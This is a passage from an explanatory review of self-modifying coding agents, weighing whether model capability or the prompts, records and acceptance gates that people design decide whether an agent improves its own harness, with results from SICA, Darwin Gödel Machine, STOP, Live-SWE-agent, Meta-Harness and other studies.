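# Whether Prompt Design or Model Capability Limits Self-Modifying Coding Agents

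## What self-modifying coding agents do, and what a threshold could mean

A coding agent is a language model connected to software, called the harness or scaffold, that lets it read files, run commands and change code until it has finished a programming task. The model only produces text. The harness selects what the model reads before each step, carries out the commands in its reply, and ends the run. A self-modifying coding agent also edits its own harness. This requires little extra software, because the harness consists of prompts and ordinary code, which the agent can already edit. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change.

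Since 2025, several groups have shown that such edits can raise an agent's score on coding tests, sometimes doubling or tripling it. The same kind of loop has added nothing or made the agent worse with other models or under other conditions. Researchers disagree about whether the difference comes from the model's ability or from how developers prompt the model and organise the work around it.

*Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) defines a harness broadly as the system around a base model that governs how the model plans, calls tools, manages its context, stores files and evaluates results. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey with a small experiment, divides the harness into four parts that an agent can edit. Context and state covers what the model sees of its earlier steps, including how the harness shortens a history that grows too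 long. Agent control limits the number of turns, breaks repetitive loops and assigns subtasks to helper agents. The action interface turns the model's text into shell commands and file edits and returns the results. Verification and recovery runs tests when the model signals that it is finished, and sends failures back for repair.

A fault in any of these parts can look like a fault in the model. Shah and Kathrotia offer a rule for telling them apart. The harness is at fault if the model's reasoning includes the right fix, or the model solves the task on at least one retry, and the run still fails because the edit tool rejected the patch's format. If every tool call works, the needed information stays available to the model and all attempts still fail on the logic of the problem, the model has reached its limit and the harness should stay as it is. The rule can misclassify a model failure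 as a harness failure, since a model that solves a task once in five tries may fail the other four because it is unreliable.

### One round of improvement

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, one of the first complete self-modifying coding agents. SICA ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, though one helper agent, used for reasoning, ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. The experiment started from a seed harness that already had several helper agents and an overseer, a second model that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck. But the harness's file tools were crude, and the agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line.

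1. Run tasks. The current version attempts a fixed set of problems: 50 from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects in which tests decide whether a fix works; 50 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench; and two sets of small exercises in editing files and finding definitions in code.
2. Read the records. The best version so far receives an instruction to look through an archive of all earlier versions and their results, and to identify an improvement.
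3. Edit the harness. The same version writes the change into its own codebase, which can take about an hour.
4. Test. The new version attempts the same problems.
5. Keep or discard. If the new version has the best overall result, it becomes the editor and the starting point for the next round. If not, it stays in the archive as an example, and the earlier best version tries again.

"Best" here means a utility that Robeyns and colleagues fixed in advance:

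U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

The harness stops work on any problem after 300 seconds and halves the utility of a run that timed out. Cost and speed together carry as much weight as correctness. A correct answer that costs $10 and takes almost 300 seconds scores about 0.5, as would an agent that gave up immediately and spent nothing. People chose this scoring before any model edited the code, and it shaped what counted as an improvement.

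Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the score on the SWE-bench Verified subset rose from 17% to 53%. The agent wrote itself tools for editing parts of a file and, in round 9, a tool that finds definitions by parsing the code. The score fell to 14% after the first edit, reached 38% in round 4, was back down to 27% in round 13, and reached 53% in round 14. Only four of the 15 rounds set a new record. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so many of the smaller changes may be noise. The same tasks were also used to choose the editor for the next round, which biases the best score upwards.

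Neither effect is large enough to explain a rise of 36 points. The time limit may explain a good part of it. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that allowing five minutes per problem probably held the starting score below what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could otherwise reach, and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing. The agent's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 65% to 71%. A separate run on mathematics and science questions brought little improvement. On those two tests, o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% at its high reasoning setting, while the agent built around it averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning aids interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

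SICA's developers mainly complained that, although the model could write the code for a new feature, it was hard to get it to propose ideas that were at once novel, feasible and interesting. A poor idea led to a long editing session and then an expensive benchmark run. Early ideas also influenced later ones. When the model fixated on caching open files at the start of a run, it tended to keep proposing variations on that idea. This could be a limit of the model, but it could just as easily come from a loop that kept showing the model its own earlier ideas. Because SICA used only one configuration, its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

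In the same spring, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a different arrangement with the same main model in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Their system uses test results instead of a proof. It keeps an archive of every new agent that compiles and can still edit code, including agents that score worse than their parents. Any agent in the archive can become the parent of the next version. Its chance of being chosen rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, so a childless agent at 20% is about as likely to be chosen as one at 50% with nine children. This is meant to preserve versions whose ideas prove useful later, and two agents in the line that led to the best one did score below their parents. After 80 rounds, which took two weeks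 and cost about $22,000, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. A variant that kept only the latest working agent ended at 23%, and one that always branched from the best agent, as SICA does, ended at 39.7%. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for their other benchmark, Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, where three runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

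Both systems now have successors. Those listed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) include Live-SWE-agent, which changes its tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure taken over all of an agent's descendants.

### Notation, and five thresholds

Let f stand for the solver, the model that does the tasks, and e for the editor, the model that proposes changes to the harness. Let p stand for what people design in the improvement loop. It includes the update prompt, which asks the editor for an improvement, and the rest of the procedure: the records the editor sees, the parts it may change, the number of attempts, and the acceptance gate, a test that an edit must pass before the loop keeps it. Starting from the seed harness h₀, the editor arrives at a new harness h′. If S(f, h) is the score of solver f in harness h, the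 gain is

Δ(f, e, p) = S(f, h′) − S(f, h₀).

The last term, the solver's score in the seed harness, is its base capability. In strict self-modification, e and f are the same model. The new harness also depends on the solver, because the editor usually works from the solver's failures. Shah and Kathrotia formulate the loop's aim as a constrained search for the harness with the highest expected success rate among those that stay within a budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and pass the gate. Both constraints are part of p.

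The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why the three letters need to be kept separate. Zhang and colleagues ran other models in the harness that had evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 19% in the seed harness to 59.5% in the evolved one, while o3-mini went from 23% to 33%. The editor and the procedure were the same for both, yet one solver gained four times as much as the other. For Polyglot, they evolved a harness with o3-mini as the solver, and its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The two Claude models gained little more than one point each in that harness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over between models, but their SWE-bench figures support this much better than their Polyglot figures do.

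In this notation, a threshold is a boundary between combinations of f, e and p that succeed and those that fail. But "succeed" has at least five meanings, and a model can meet one without meeting the next.

The weakest threshold is that the agent attempts an edit. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine meet it by design, since the agent is told to make an edit in every round. An agent that can choose whether to edit its harness may have a good reason not to, for example if its failures come from the model, so the absence of edits is poor evidence that it can't make them.

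Next, the edited code has to run, and many attempts fail at this step. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, only 51.3% of new agents on SWE-bench could still perform basic code editing after modifying themselves. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a stricter check, confirming that the newly written lines execute during a task, because code that never runs has no effect and can therefore pass any test.

A working edit may still be useless, so the third meaning requires scores to rise on held-out tasks, those that played no part in proposing or selecting edits. SICA's 53% does not meet this standard because it was measured on tasks that also guided the search. The evidence for the Darwin Gödel Machine is better. Its diagnosis step had access to the benchmark's private tests for failed tasks, which could have led to memorised answers, though Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the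 logs. More persuasively, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the seed agent, even though its evolution included no Polyglot tasks.

The fourth meaning is that gains continue over several rounds, each building on the last. A single large repair, such as replacing a tool that overwrites whole files, can raise a score a lot without leading to further gains. SICA set new best scores in rounds 3, 4, 9 and 14, which suggests that its gains continued, but with long gaps. The Darwin Gödel Machine ended at 23% without its archive, which suggests that how long a loop keeps improving depends on p as well as on the model.

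The most demanding meaning of a threshold is that the edited agent becomes a better editor, so that improvements lead to further improvements. Zhang and colleagues tested this by letting the seed agent make every edit while the archive worked as before. The best score fell from 50% to 39% on SWE-bench and from 38% to 28% on the Polyglot subset, as one would expect if edited agents edit better. The share of new agents that could still edit code also fell, from 51.3% to 32.5%. But this share was just as low in the variant without an archive, where edited agents did the editing, so better editing cannot fully explain the full system's higher share. Each SWE-bench comparison also seems to rest on one run, and the full system cost about twice as much to run as either variant. Zhang and colleagues state that their design assumes an agent that solves more coding tasks is also better at improving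 itself.

The distinction between these meanings matters to the dispute because people often treat evidence about one as evidence about another. For example, a model that breaks its own code half the time may still improve its held-out score if the gate removes the failures, but one improvement doesn't show that the model can improve its score again.

### Prompt design in the narrow and the wide sense

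In the narrow sense, prompt design is the wording of the update prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who print theirs in full, ask for one detailed plan to improve the agent's general coding ability. They warn against solutions that fit only one repository, forcing the agent to use a particular tool, and loops that might never end. For Polyglot, they added instructions on where to place certain fields in a tool's description. Some of these instructions seem to come from mistakes the developers had watched earlier versions make, so even prompt design in the narrow sense can include a good deal of human engineering knowledge.

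In the wide sense, prompt design covers all of p. The update prompt of the Darwin Gödel Machine comes with the agent's code, the log of a failed task, the attempted fix, and the private tests and their results. An editor given less material might do worse with the same wording. The procedure also determines which model reads this material. Zhang and colleagues gave the diagnosis to OpenAI's o1, which they judged the best reasoner then available, and passed its proposal to the coding agent as a task description. The editor in their system was therefore two models. o1 supplied the ideas, which Robeyns and colleagues had found so hard to obtain, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to one agent doing both jobs.

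Some systems also let the agent edit p itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as systems in which the agent can rewrite the procedure that produces its modifications. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not edit the archive or the choice of parents. People still write the first version of an editable p, but each round of changes makes it harder to separate the editor's ability from the design of the procedure.

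The word "prompt" is also ambiguous. It can mean the update prompt, which instructs the editor, or the prompts inside the harness, which instruct the solver and are among the things the editor rewrites. In SICA the two overlap, because the agent that edits the harness runs under prompts it can change. A finding that "prompts do not help" could therefore mean that rewording the update prompt made no difference, or that the editor achieved nothing by rewriting the solver's prompts.

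Shah and Kathrotia's experiment is relevant to the solver's instructions. They started from a 142-line harness, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as solver and Gemini 4 Carbon as the main editor. They measured the results on 40 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another selection of real bug reports.

| What the editor could change | Held-out tasks solved | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (seed harness) | 2 of 40 | 114,800 |
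| A file of written rules for the solver | 1 of 40 | 60,500 |
| All code at once, without a gate | 17 of 40 | 451,600 |
| One part of the code at a time, with a gate | 16 of 40 | 46,700 |

The first written rule forbade the solver to finish with an empty or untested change. Yet on the half of the tasks from a repository the search had never touched, the share of runs that ended without such a check rose from 15% to 30%. When the editor put a similar ban into code, the share fell to zero. The difference between one and two solved tasks is not meaningful, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between either and sixteen. The gate's main benefit was lower token use rather than higher accuracy. It rejected a proposal to raise the turn limit from 12 to 18, which had improved the score on development tasks but lowered it on validation tasks and exceeded the token budget. The ungated editor raised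 the same limit to 28, solved one more task than the gated one, and used almost ten times as many tokens.

The comparison is not quite even, since the gated search ran 100 trial tasks and the other two searches ran 24 each. Shah and Kathrotia varied which part of the harness could change and which test the changes had to pass, and this moved the result from failure to success with the same solver and largely the same editor. They did not set out to compare wordings of the request to the editor, so the comparison does not test prompt design in the narrow sense.

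### The competing views

On the capability view, a model below a certain level of ability cannot find or write useful changes, whatever the prompt. Weng leans this way because STOP, an early self-improving program, improved with GPT-4 but got worse with weaker models. On the procedure view, many models already have enough ability, and the outcome depends on the evidence, editable parts and gate that people give them. In Self-Harness, for example, three different models improved their own harnesses under a strict gate. On a third view, writing a good edit and benefiting from it are separate abilities, so e and f each have their own threshold. On the elicitation view, harness edits only draw out ability the model already has, and the size of the gain depends on how much of that ability the seed harness left unused.

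## The case that model capability sets the threshold

The capability view predicts that if researchers change only the model and keep the seed harness, the update prompt and the rest of the procedure the same, the gain will depend on the model and will be zero or negative below some level of ability. Experiments from 2023, 2025 and 2026 did this, and in each of them at least one of the weaker models ended with a lower score than it started with.

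### STOP and the first comparison of models

The earliest of these experiments is STOP, whose results Weng cites in favour of the capability view. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called the seed improver. An improver takes a piece of code s, a utility u that scores code, and a language model L. It sends the model the code and a description of the utility, requests several improved versions, scores the replies, and returns the best one:

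s′ = I(u, s, L)

Because an improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself, provided there is some way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues score an improver by the quality of the programs it returns on a set D of training tasks. They call this average the meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Each round applies the current improver to its own code:

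I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

In round 1, the seed improver I₀ rewrites itself and returns I₁. In round 2, I₁ does the rewriting, so changes made in one round can improve or harm later ones. The improver is a small harness, and the same model L acts as both editor and solver. When the model rewrites the improver, its prompt contains only placeholders for the training task, so it can't write an answer to that task into the improver's code.

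The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program receives ten-bit strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even, but a few of the labels are wrong. The program must then predict the labels of new strings within a short time limit, where guessing gives 50%. With a March 2023 version of GPT-4, the average score on new instances of the puzzle across five independent runs rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement, though a single run could still score lower from one round to the next.

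Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, from the fourth round of a run, and tested it on five other problems. It beat the seed improver on all of them. The score rose from 21% to 75% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which matches facilities to locations.

The weaker models did much worse with the same seed improver. With GPT-3.5, only three of 25 runs (12%) improved by 3% or more, and the average score fell. Scores also fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, but more slowly, partly because many of its edits were small and harmless, such as better documentation or a reworded prompt.

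GPT-3.5 generally proposed reasonable ideas, including genetic algorithms and local search, but its code for them was too simple or wrong. Some of its edits made the improver replace random strings in the code it was working on, with a low probability for each line. If the chance of damage were 1% per line, a 20-line solution would stay intact 82% of the time and a 100-line improver only 37% of the time. Such an edit can look harmless on a short training task and then break the improver when it next rewrites itself. In other cases, most of the candidates did harm and the best-scoring one was an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged, so progress stopped once the loop selected it.

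These results fit the capability view, but the procedure did not treat the models equally. Zelikman and colleagues considered several seed prompts and kept the one that drew the most novel proposals from GPT-4. The prompt includes instructions to be creative and to make an improvement that is "novel and non-trivial". Those instructions may not suit a model whose ideas are already better than its code, and nobody tested whether GPT-3.5 would have done better if asked for small, safe changes. The seed improver also chooses only among the new candidates, so if all of them are worse than the current version, a worse version replaces it.

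GPT-4 made some of the same mistakes. Many of its genetic algorithms mutated code by changing random characters, which almost never produces a working program. It seems to have written enough good candidates for the selection step to find one. If so, the threshold depends partly on the number of attempts. If 2% of a model's proposals are good, ten attempts will include a good one 18% of the time, and 100 attempts will 87% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that stronger scaffolding and a larger budget might overcome some of the weaker models' limitations. All three models are also weak by the standards of 2026, so STOP does not show where a threshold would lie today.

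### Four models and a 49-line seed

The best recent evidence for the capability view comes from *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), which compared four newer models on a wider range of work. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, along with GLM-5.3 and the weaker GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Each model was both editor and solver, and used the harness it was editing for both jobs.

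All four started from the same 49-line Python file. It holds a few sentences of instructions, one tool for running shell commands, and a loop that stops when the model replies without calling a tool. It does not limit a command's output length or running time, and it cannot shorten a conversation history that has grown too long for the model to accept.

The experiment had five rounds. In each round, the model attempted 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of long engineering tasks on the command line, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of bugs in large code repositories. GAIA2 simulates phone apps in which new messages keep arriving. OfficeQA Pro requires calculations from old US Treasury bulletins. In τ³-Bench banking, the agent serves a simulated bank customer. After the tasks, a fresh session of the same model received the complete records and scores and edited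 the harness.

Every model received the same update prompt, which included a warning that the harness would face unseen tasks and that memorised answers would be worthless. Each model decided for itself which records to read and what to change. The number of lines a model could add fell from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth. The loop checked that each new version ran, then accepted it without comparing its score with the old version's.

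Xu measured the results on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks. For comparison, each model also ran in a production harness, one built by engineers for everyday use. The GPT models ran in Codex and the GLM models in Claude Code.

| Model | Seed harness | Production harness | Own harness after five rounds | Gain over seed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75 | 58.88 | 59.01 | +5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) |
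| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69 | 59.56 | 60.64 | +4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18 | 54.33 | 55.12 | +1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 | 54.77 | 37.24 | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

The intervals show how much the gain might vary with a different set of held-out tasks. They don't cover variation in the editing itself, which could go differently if the same model started again. Only Sol ran the whole process more than once. Its three runs ended at 60.71, 60.99 and 60.23, so this variation was small, at least for Sol.

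Sol's harness from the first run also scored an average of 12.47 points above the seed on five benchmarks not used in the editing. Most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research in a large collection of web pages, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The seed had often failed there because a single search printed more text than the model could accept, and Sol's harness shortened long outputs. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.58 points, with an interval that includes zero.

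Xu concludes that the stronger model in each family gains more from editing its harness. The evidence for the GLM family is weak. The intervals for GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash overlap over most of their range, and Flash may have had little to gain from any harness, since Claude Code raised its score by only 1.15 points. Flash did introduce faults into its harness, such as attaching an extra copy of every tool result, which filled up the history sooner. But its harness still matched the one professional engineers had built, as did those of GLM-5.3 and Sol. The case for a capability threshold therefore depends mainly on Luna.

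### How Luna made its harness worse

All four models added history compaction in the first round. This code shrinks the conversation when it approaches the model's context limit, and long tasks can't continue without it. The GLM models' versions kept every message and shortened only long tool outputs. Luna's version deleted old messages and protected only the system prompt and the task description.

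This can work on a bug-fixing task because the description contains the whole assignment. But in GAIA2 and the banking benchmark, the user's request reaches the model later, as the result of a tool call. Luna's code treated the request as old history and could delete it. When it did, the model no longer had the request, so it inspected the environment repeatedly and ran out of time.

The next three rounds made this worse. Luna attributed the longer runs to the agent repeating useless attempts, so it reduced the history kept after compaction in steps from 480,000 characters to 48,000. At about four characters per token, that left roughly 12,000 tokens, while the model could accept 258,400. Each cut removed more of the information the agent needed, which lengthened the runs further and seemed to justify the next cut.

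By the end, Luna's harness had deleted the user's request in 89 of the 100 held-out GAIA2 runs. The share of all runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. Scores fell from 43 to 28 on GAIA2, from 28 to 12 on banking, and from 51 to 34 on SWE-Bench Pro. They did not change on Terminal-Bench and rose by two points on OfficeQA Pro.

The comparison with Codex shows that Luna failed as an editor, not as a solver. As a solver, Luna gained 8.30 points when it moved from the seed to Codex, with an interval from 4.1 to 12.6. In the harness it wrote for itself, it scored 17.53 points lower than in Codex. Because the same solver did well in Codex, a general inability to work with anything more complex than the seed can't explain the lower score.

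This argument is stronger than the one from STOP, which never ran GPT-3.5 in a harness written by someone else to test what the model was able to use. The update prompt also suggested that each model keep notes on whether its earlier edits had worked as expected. Luna had the run records, the scores and a reason to look for its own mistakes, but it still misidentified the cause.

But Codex's result proves only that a better harness for Luna existed, not that no procedure would have enabled Luna to write one. Several facts in Xu's paper count against the second conclusion.

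Sol made the same first mistake as Luna in one of its three runs, writing compaction code that deleted old messages. The code discarded the customer's requests in all 11 banking runs that used it, and only one of those 11 succeeded. Sol's other two runs kept every message. Whether a model starts with this flaw may therefore be partly luck, and Luna's experiment ran only once. Luna differed from Sol in making the flaw worse three times. Nobody knows how often it would do so again, but repeating the experiment would be cheap, because Luna's five rounds cost about $42, compared with $650 for Sol's first run.

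There is also evidence that Luna can improve a harness. In earlier trials, Xu had it edit the seed using only Terminal-Bench tasks. The held-out score rose from 51.72 to 62.07 in all three trials with two or more rounds of editing, and barely moved in the one trial with a single round. These trials used higher reasoning effort than the main experiment and one benchmark instead of five, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The improved score is also well below the 73.56 that Luna reached with Codex on the same benchmark in the main experiment. Still, the same weights produced useful edits under some conditions and harmful ones under others, which is hard to explain by a fixed limit on what the model can do.

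GLM-5.3-Flash also did better when the problem was narrower. In a second stage, Flash and Sol each spent two more rounds on Claw-Eval, a benchmark that includes tasks with images and video. Almost all of these multimodal tasks timed out in Flash's first batch because its harness had no way to view an image. Flash added a viewing tool in the next round. Its score on held-out multimodal tasks rose by 16.98 points, compared with 10.42 for Sol. Xu attributes this to how concentrated and obvious the problem was, and suggests that editing requires the most ability when the causes of failure are spread over several domains. If so, the ability a model needs would depend on the evidence people choose to show it.

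The missing acceptance test matters for the same reason. Because no one compared scores before and after an edit, the outcome depended almost entirely on the editor's own judgment, which Xu notes is riskier with weaker models. But the strongest model, Sol, also made a harmful edit in the last round of the second stage. It added a rule that ended a task as soon as the agent had sent the user a message, although one category of GAIA2 tasks requires the agent to continue after its first message. Sol's harness had solved eight of the 20 held-out tasks in that category and now solved none, and its GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. Luna's result therefore shows how much ability a model needs when nothing checks its edits, and it may need less with an acceptance test.

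Finally, identical instructions may suit some models better than others. Luna used about 2.5 million input tokens over its five editing sessions, while Sol used between 6.9 and 12.8 million in each of its runs and GLM-5.3 used 23.2 million. These totals include text that the harness resends with every call, so they only roughly measure how much each model read, but they suggest that Luna looked at less of the evidence. A prompt that required it to examine more records before editing might have helped, but Xu gave all four models the same freedom. The limit on new lines also came from early trials with Sol, whose harness had grown too quickly without one. As with STOP's seed prompt, a strong model's behaviour had shaped part of the procedure before the comparison began.

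### Tools written during a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests more models with a lighter form of self-modification. It starts from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. While working on a bug, the agent can write scripts and use them as tools, such as a search tool that skips irrelevant folders or a viewer for the file format of a library catalogue. The control loop stays the same, and the agent doesn't carry its tools over to the next task.

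The changes to the original harness are all prompts. The opening prompt explains how to make tools and gives examples. After every step, a short message prompts the model to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help. Xia and colleagues compared this version with plain mini-SWE-agent on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified for one group of models and all 500 for another.

| Model | 50 problems: plain harness → with tool-making | 500 problems: plain harness → with tool-making |
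|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 44% → 14% | no result |
| GPT-5-Mini | 60% → 58% | 59.8% → 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 60% → 68% | 65.0% → 68.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 58% → 64% | no result |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62% → 76% | 70.6% → 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no result | 74.2% → 77.4% |

GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model, solved 22 of the 50 problems with the plain harness and 7 with tool-making, a drop much too large to be chance. Xia and colleagues found from its runs that it failed to understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. They conclude that weaker models may lack the reasoning needed to create useful tools, and that the benefit grows as models become more powerful.

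Among the models tested on the full benchmark, the gain hardly depends on ability, so the results don't support the claim that stronger models benefit more. GPT-5-Mini lost one problem on the small set but gained 3.2 points on all 500. Gemini 3 Pro started 14 points higher and also gained 3.2. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained the most on the full set, 4.8 points, but that was about a third of its gain on the small one. Xia and colleagues reused published scores for the plain harness where they could, so the two columns may not be fully comparable, but 500 problems give a much steadier estimate than 50. GPT-5-Nano is far below all the others, which suggests a minimum level that most current models have passed.

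Even that minimum could come from the prompt. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, explaining tool-making in the opening prompt raised the score only from 62% to 64%. Adding the message after each step about whether to write another tool raised it to 76%, although the average number of tools per problem rose only from 2.9 to 3.3. That gain is six problems, so its true size is uncertain. But if a repeated reminder can help a strong model this much, it could also hurt a weak one, and it may have helped keep GPT-5-Nano in its loop. Xia and colleagues removed the message only with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so their data can't show whether a weaker model fails because it can't make useful tools or because too many reminders distract it.

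These scores also do not separate the model's ability to write tools from its ability to solve tasks with them. The agent writes a tool and uses it within the same run, so GPT-5-Nano might have written poor tools, used adequate ones badly, or spent too many of its steps on tools. GPT-5-Nano has no run equivalent to Luna's with Codex, in which the model worked with tools that others had written.

### Which capability sets the threshold?

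A capability threshold requires a measure of capability, and task scores rank these models in the wrong order. With STOP's seed improver, GPT-3.5 initially scored 65% on the parity puzzle and GPT-4 scored 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4 writing more complex programs, some of which timed out. One program tried to train a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. Judged by these scores, GPT-3.5 should have been the better candidate for self-improvement.

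Xu instead measures capability by a model's score in its production harness. This ranks the two models within each family as expected, but it fails across families. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 54.33 with Claude Code and Luna scored 54.77 with Codex, which makes them nearly equally capable by this measure. Yet GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.93 from self-modification, while Luna lost 9.23.

If capability sets the threshold, it must be something narrower than skill at solving tasks. The failures of GPT-3.5 and Luna suggest what it might be. Both models had sensible ideas. GPT-3.5 proposed recognised search methods, and in its first two rounds Luna added the same three basic repairs as the stronger models: shorter outputs, time limits for commands, and history compaction. But GPT-3.5 wrote code that didn't carry out its ideas properly, and Luna misread the effects of code it had already written. The SICA paper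 reports the opposite problem, a model that could write the code but was short of good ideas. A seed harness with obvious faults probably makes ideas easier to find, which would leave coding and diagnosis as the harder parts.

This narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test. If the only evidence that a model has the required ability is that its edits worked, then the claim that ability decides whether edits work is true by definition. A proper test needs a separate measure of editing skill, such as how much each model's edits improve the same solver. None of the three experiments measured this, and *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) reports that editing skill is roughly the same across models.

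## The case that prompts and procedure set the threshold

GPT-5.6 Luna improved its harness under some conditions and damaged it under others, as the procedure view would lead us to expect. On this view, a fixed model can succeed or fail at improving itself depending on which records it sees, which parts of the harness it may change, and how people check its edits. Changing p alone should then turn the gain Δ(f, e, p) from zero or negative to positive.

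*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts this view most plainly, arguing that the bottleneck in automatic harness improvement is observability, not the agent's ability. Observability here means how clearly the editor can see what it may change, what went wrong in past runs, and whether its earlier edits worked.

### What the editor can read

A test of this claim should keep the editor and the solver the same and change only the procedure. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. Its editor is Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding agent Claude Code. Whenever the loop tests a candidate harness, it saves the code, scores and complete run records in a folder. The editor searches these folders with ordinary terminal commands, decides which failures to study, and writes new candidates.

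The comparison used text classification. The solver, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, saw labelled examples one at a time and then had to label new cases, for instance by naming the criminal charge that fits a case description or the disease that fits a set of symptoms. Lee and colleagues ran the search with three levels of evidence, and the editor could read the candidates' code and scores at every level.

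| What else the editor could read | Median candidate | Best candidate | Candidates that beat the solver working without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Summaries of the runs | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Full run records | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

Full records raised the median candidate's score by about 15 points, putting it above the best candidate from either of the other searches. The summaries written by a language model made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that summaries leave out the details an editor needs to trace a failure to a decision in the harness.

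The gap may even be the difference between failure and success. The search began with several existing harnesses. The best, ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), keeps a written playbook of lessons for the model and scored 40.9% on separate test tasks. The scores in the table come from the search tasks and are probably higher than test scores would be, since the harness Lee and colleagues finally selected scored 48.6% on the test tasks. An editor whose best candidate reached only 41.3% on the search tasks may therefore not have improved on ACE.

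Lee and colleagues also put the same editor into four other search methods and allowed each the same number of tests. The best candidates scored between 40.2% and 45.6%. One method, which asked for independent rewrites of the seed and kept the best one, reached 44.2%, slightly more than the search that could learn from earlier code and scores. The methods could still differ in how much they read. In the largest Meta-Harness experiments, a single test produced up to ten million tokens of records, while earlier methods worked with at most 30,000 per step. Some of Meta-Harness's advantage could therefore come from the extra computation.

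This is good evidence that p matters, but weaker evidence of where a threshold lies. Lee and colleagues describe their editor as particularly strong and leave the comparison of different editors to future work. They showed that a strong editor does badly without run records, but this doesn't establish that a weak one would do well with them. In a footnote, they say this way of working probably became practical only after coding agents improved considerably around early 2026. If they are right, detailed run records help only an editor that is good enough to use them.

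The same loop edited a harness for Terminal-Bench 2, an earlier release of the command-line benchmark in Xu's experiment. The editor read a median of 82 files per round, about as many run records as code files. Its first two candidates each combined a plausible repair with a new prompt that told the solver to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%, against 64.4% for the starting harness. In the third round, the editor blamed the prompt for leading the solver to delete files it still needed. The repairs without the prompt scored 63.3%. After three more failures, the editor stopped changing the control loop. It wrote a command that listed the installed languages, package managers and files before the solver's first step, and this became the best candidate so far.

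Lee and colleagues present the episode as causal reasoning that requires full records. The editor did need its earlier candidates and their results to see what the two failures had in common. Its diagnosis is sensible, but the four scores provide little evidence for it. They correspond to 58, 53, 52 and 57 successes in 90 trials, and differences of five or six trials can easily arise by chance.

The final harness solved 76.4% of the tasks with Opus 4.6 as solver, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it extends. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it solved 37.6%, compared with 33.7% for Terminus-KIRA. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final scores, so neither result comes from held-out tasks.

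### Self-Harness and the weaker models

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a weaker model can improve its own harness. It comes from a different team than the Darwin Gödel Machine. In its loop, the same model solves the tasks and edits the harness. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, covered only Terminal-Bench 2.0. All the figures given here come from the latest version, which covers three models on three benchmarks.

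Each round has three stages.

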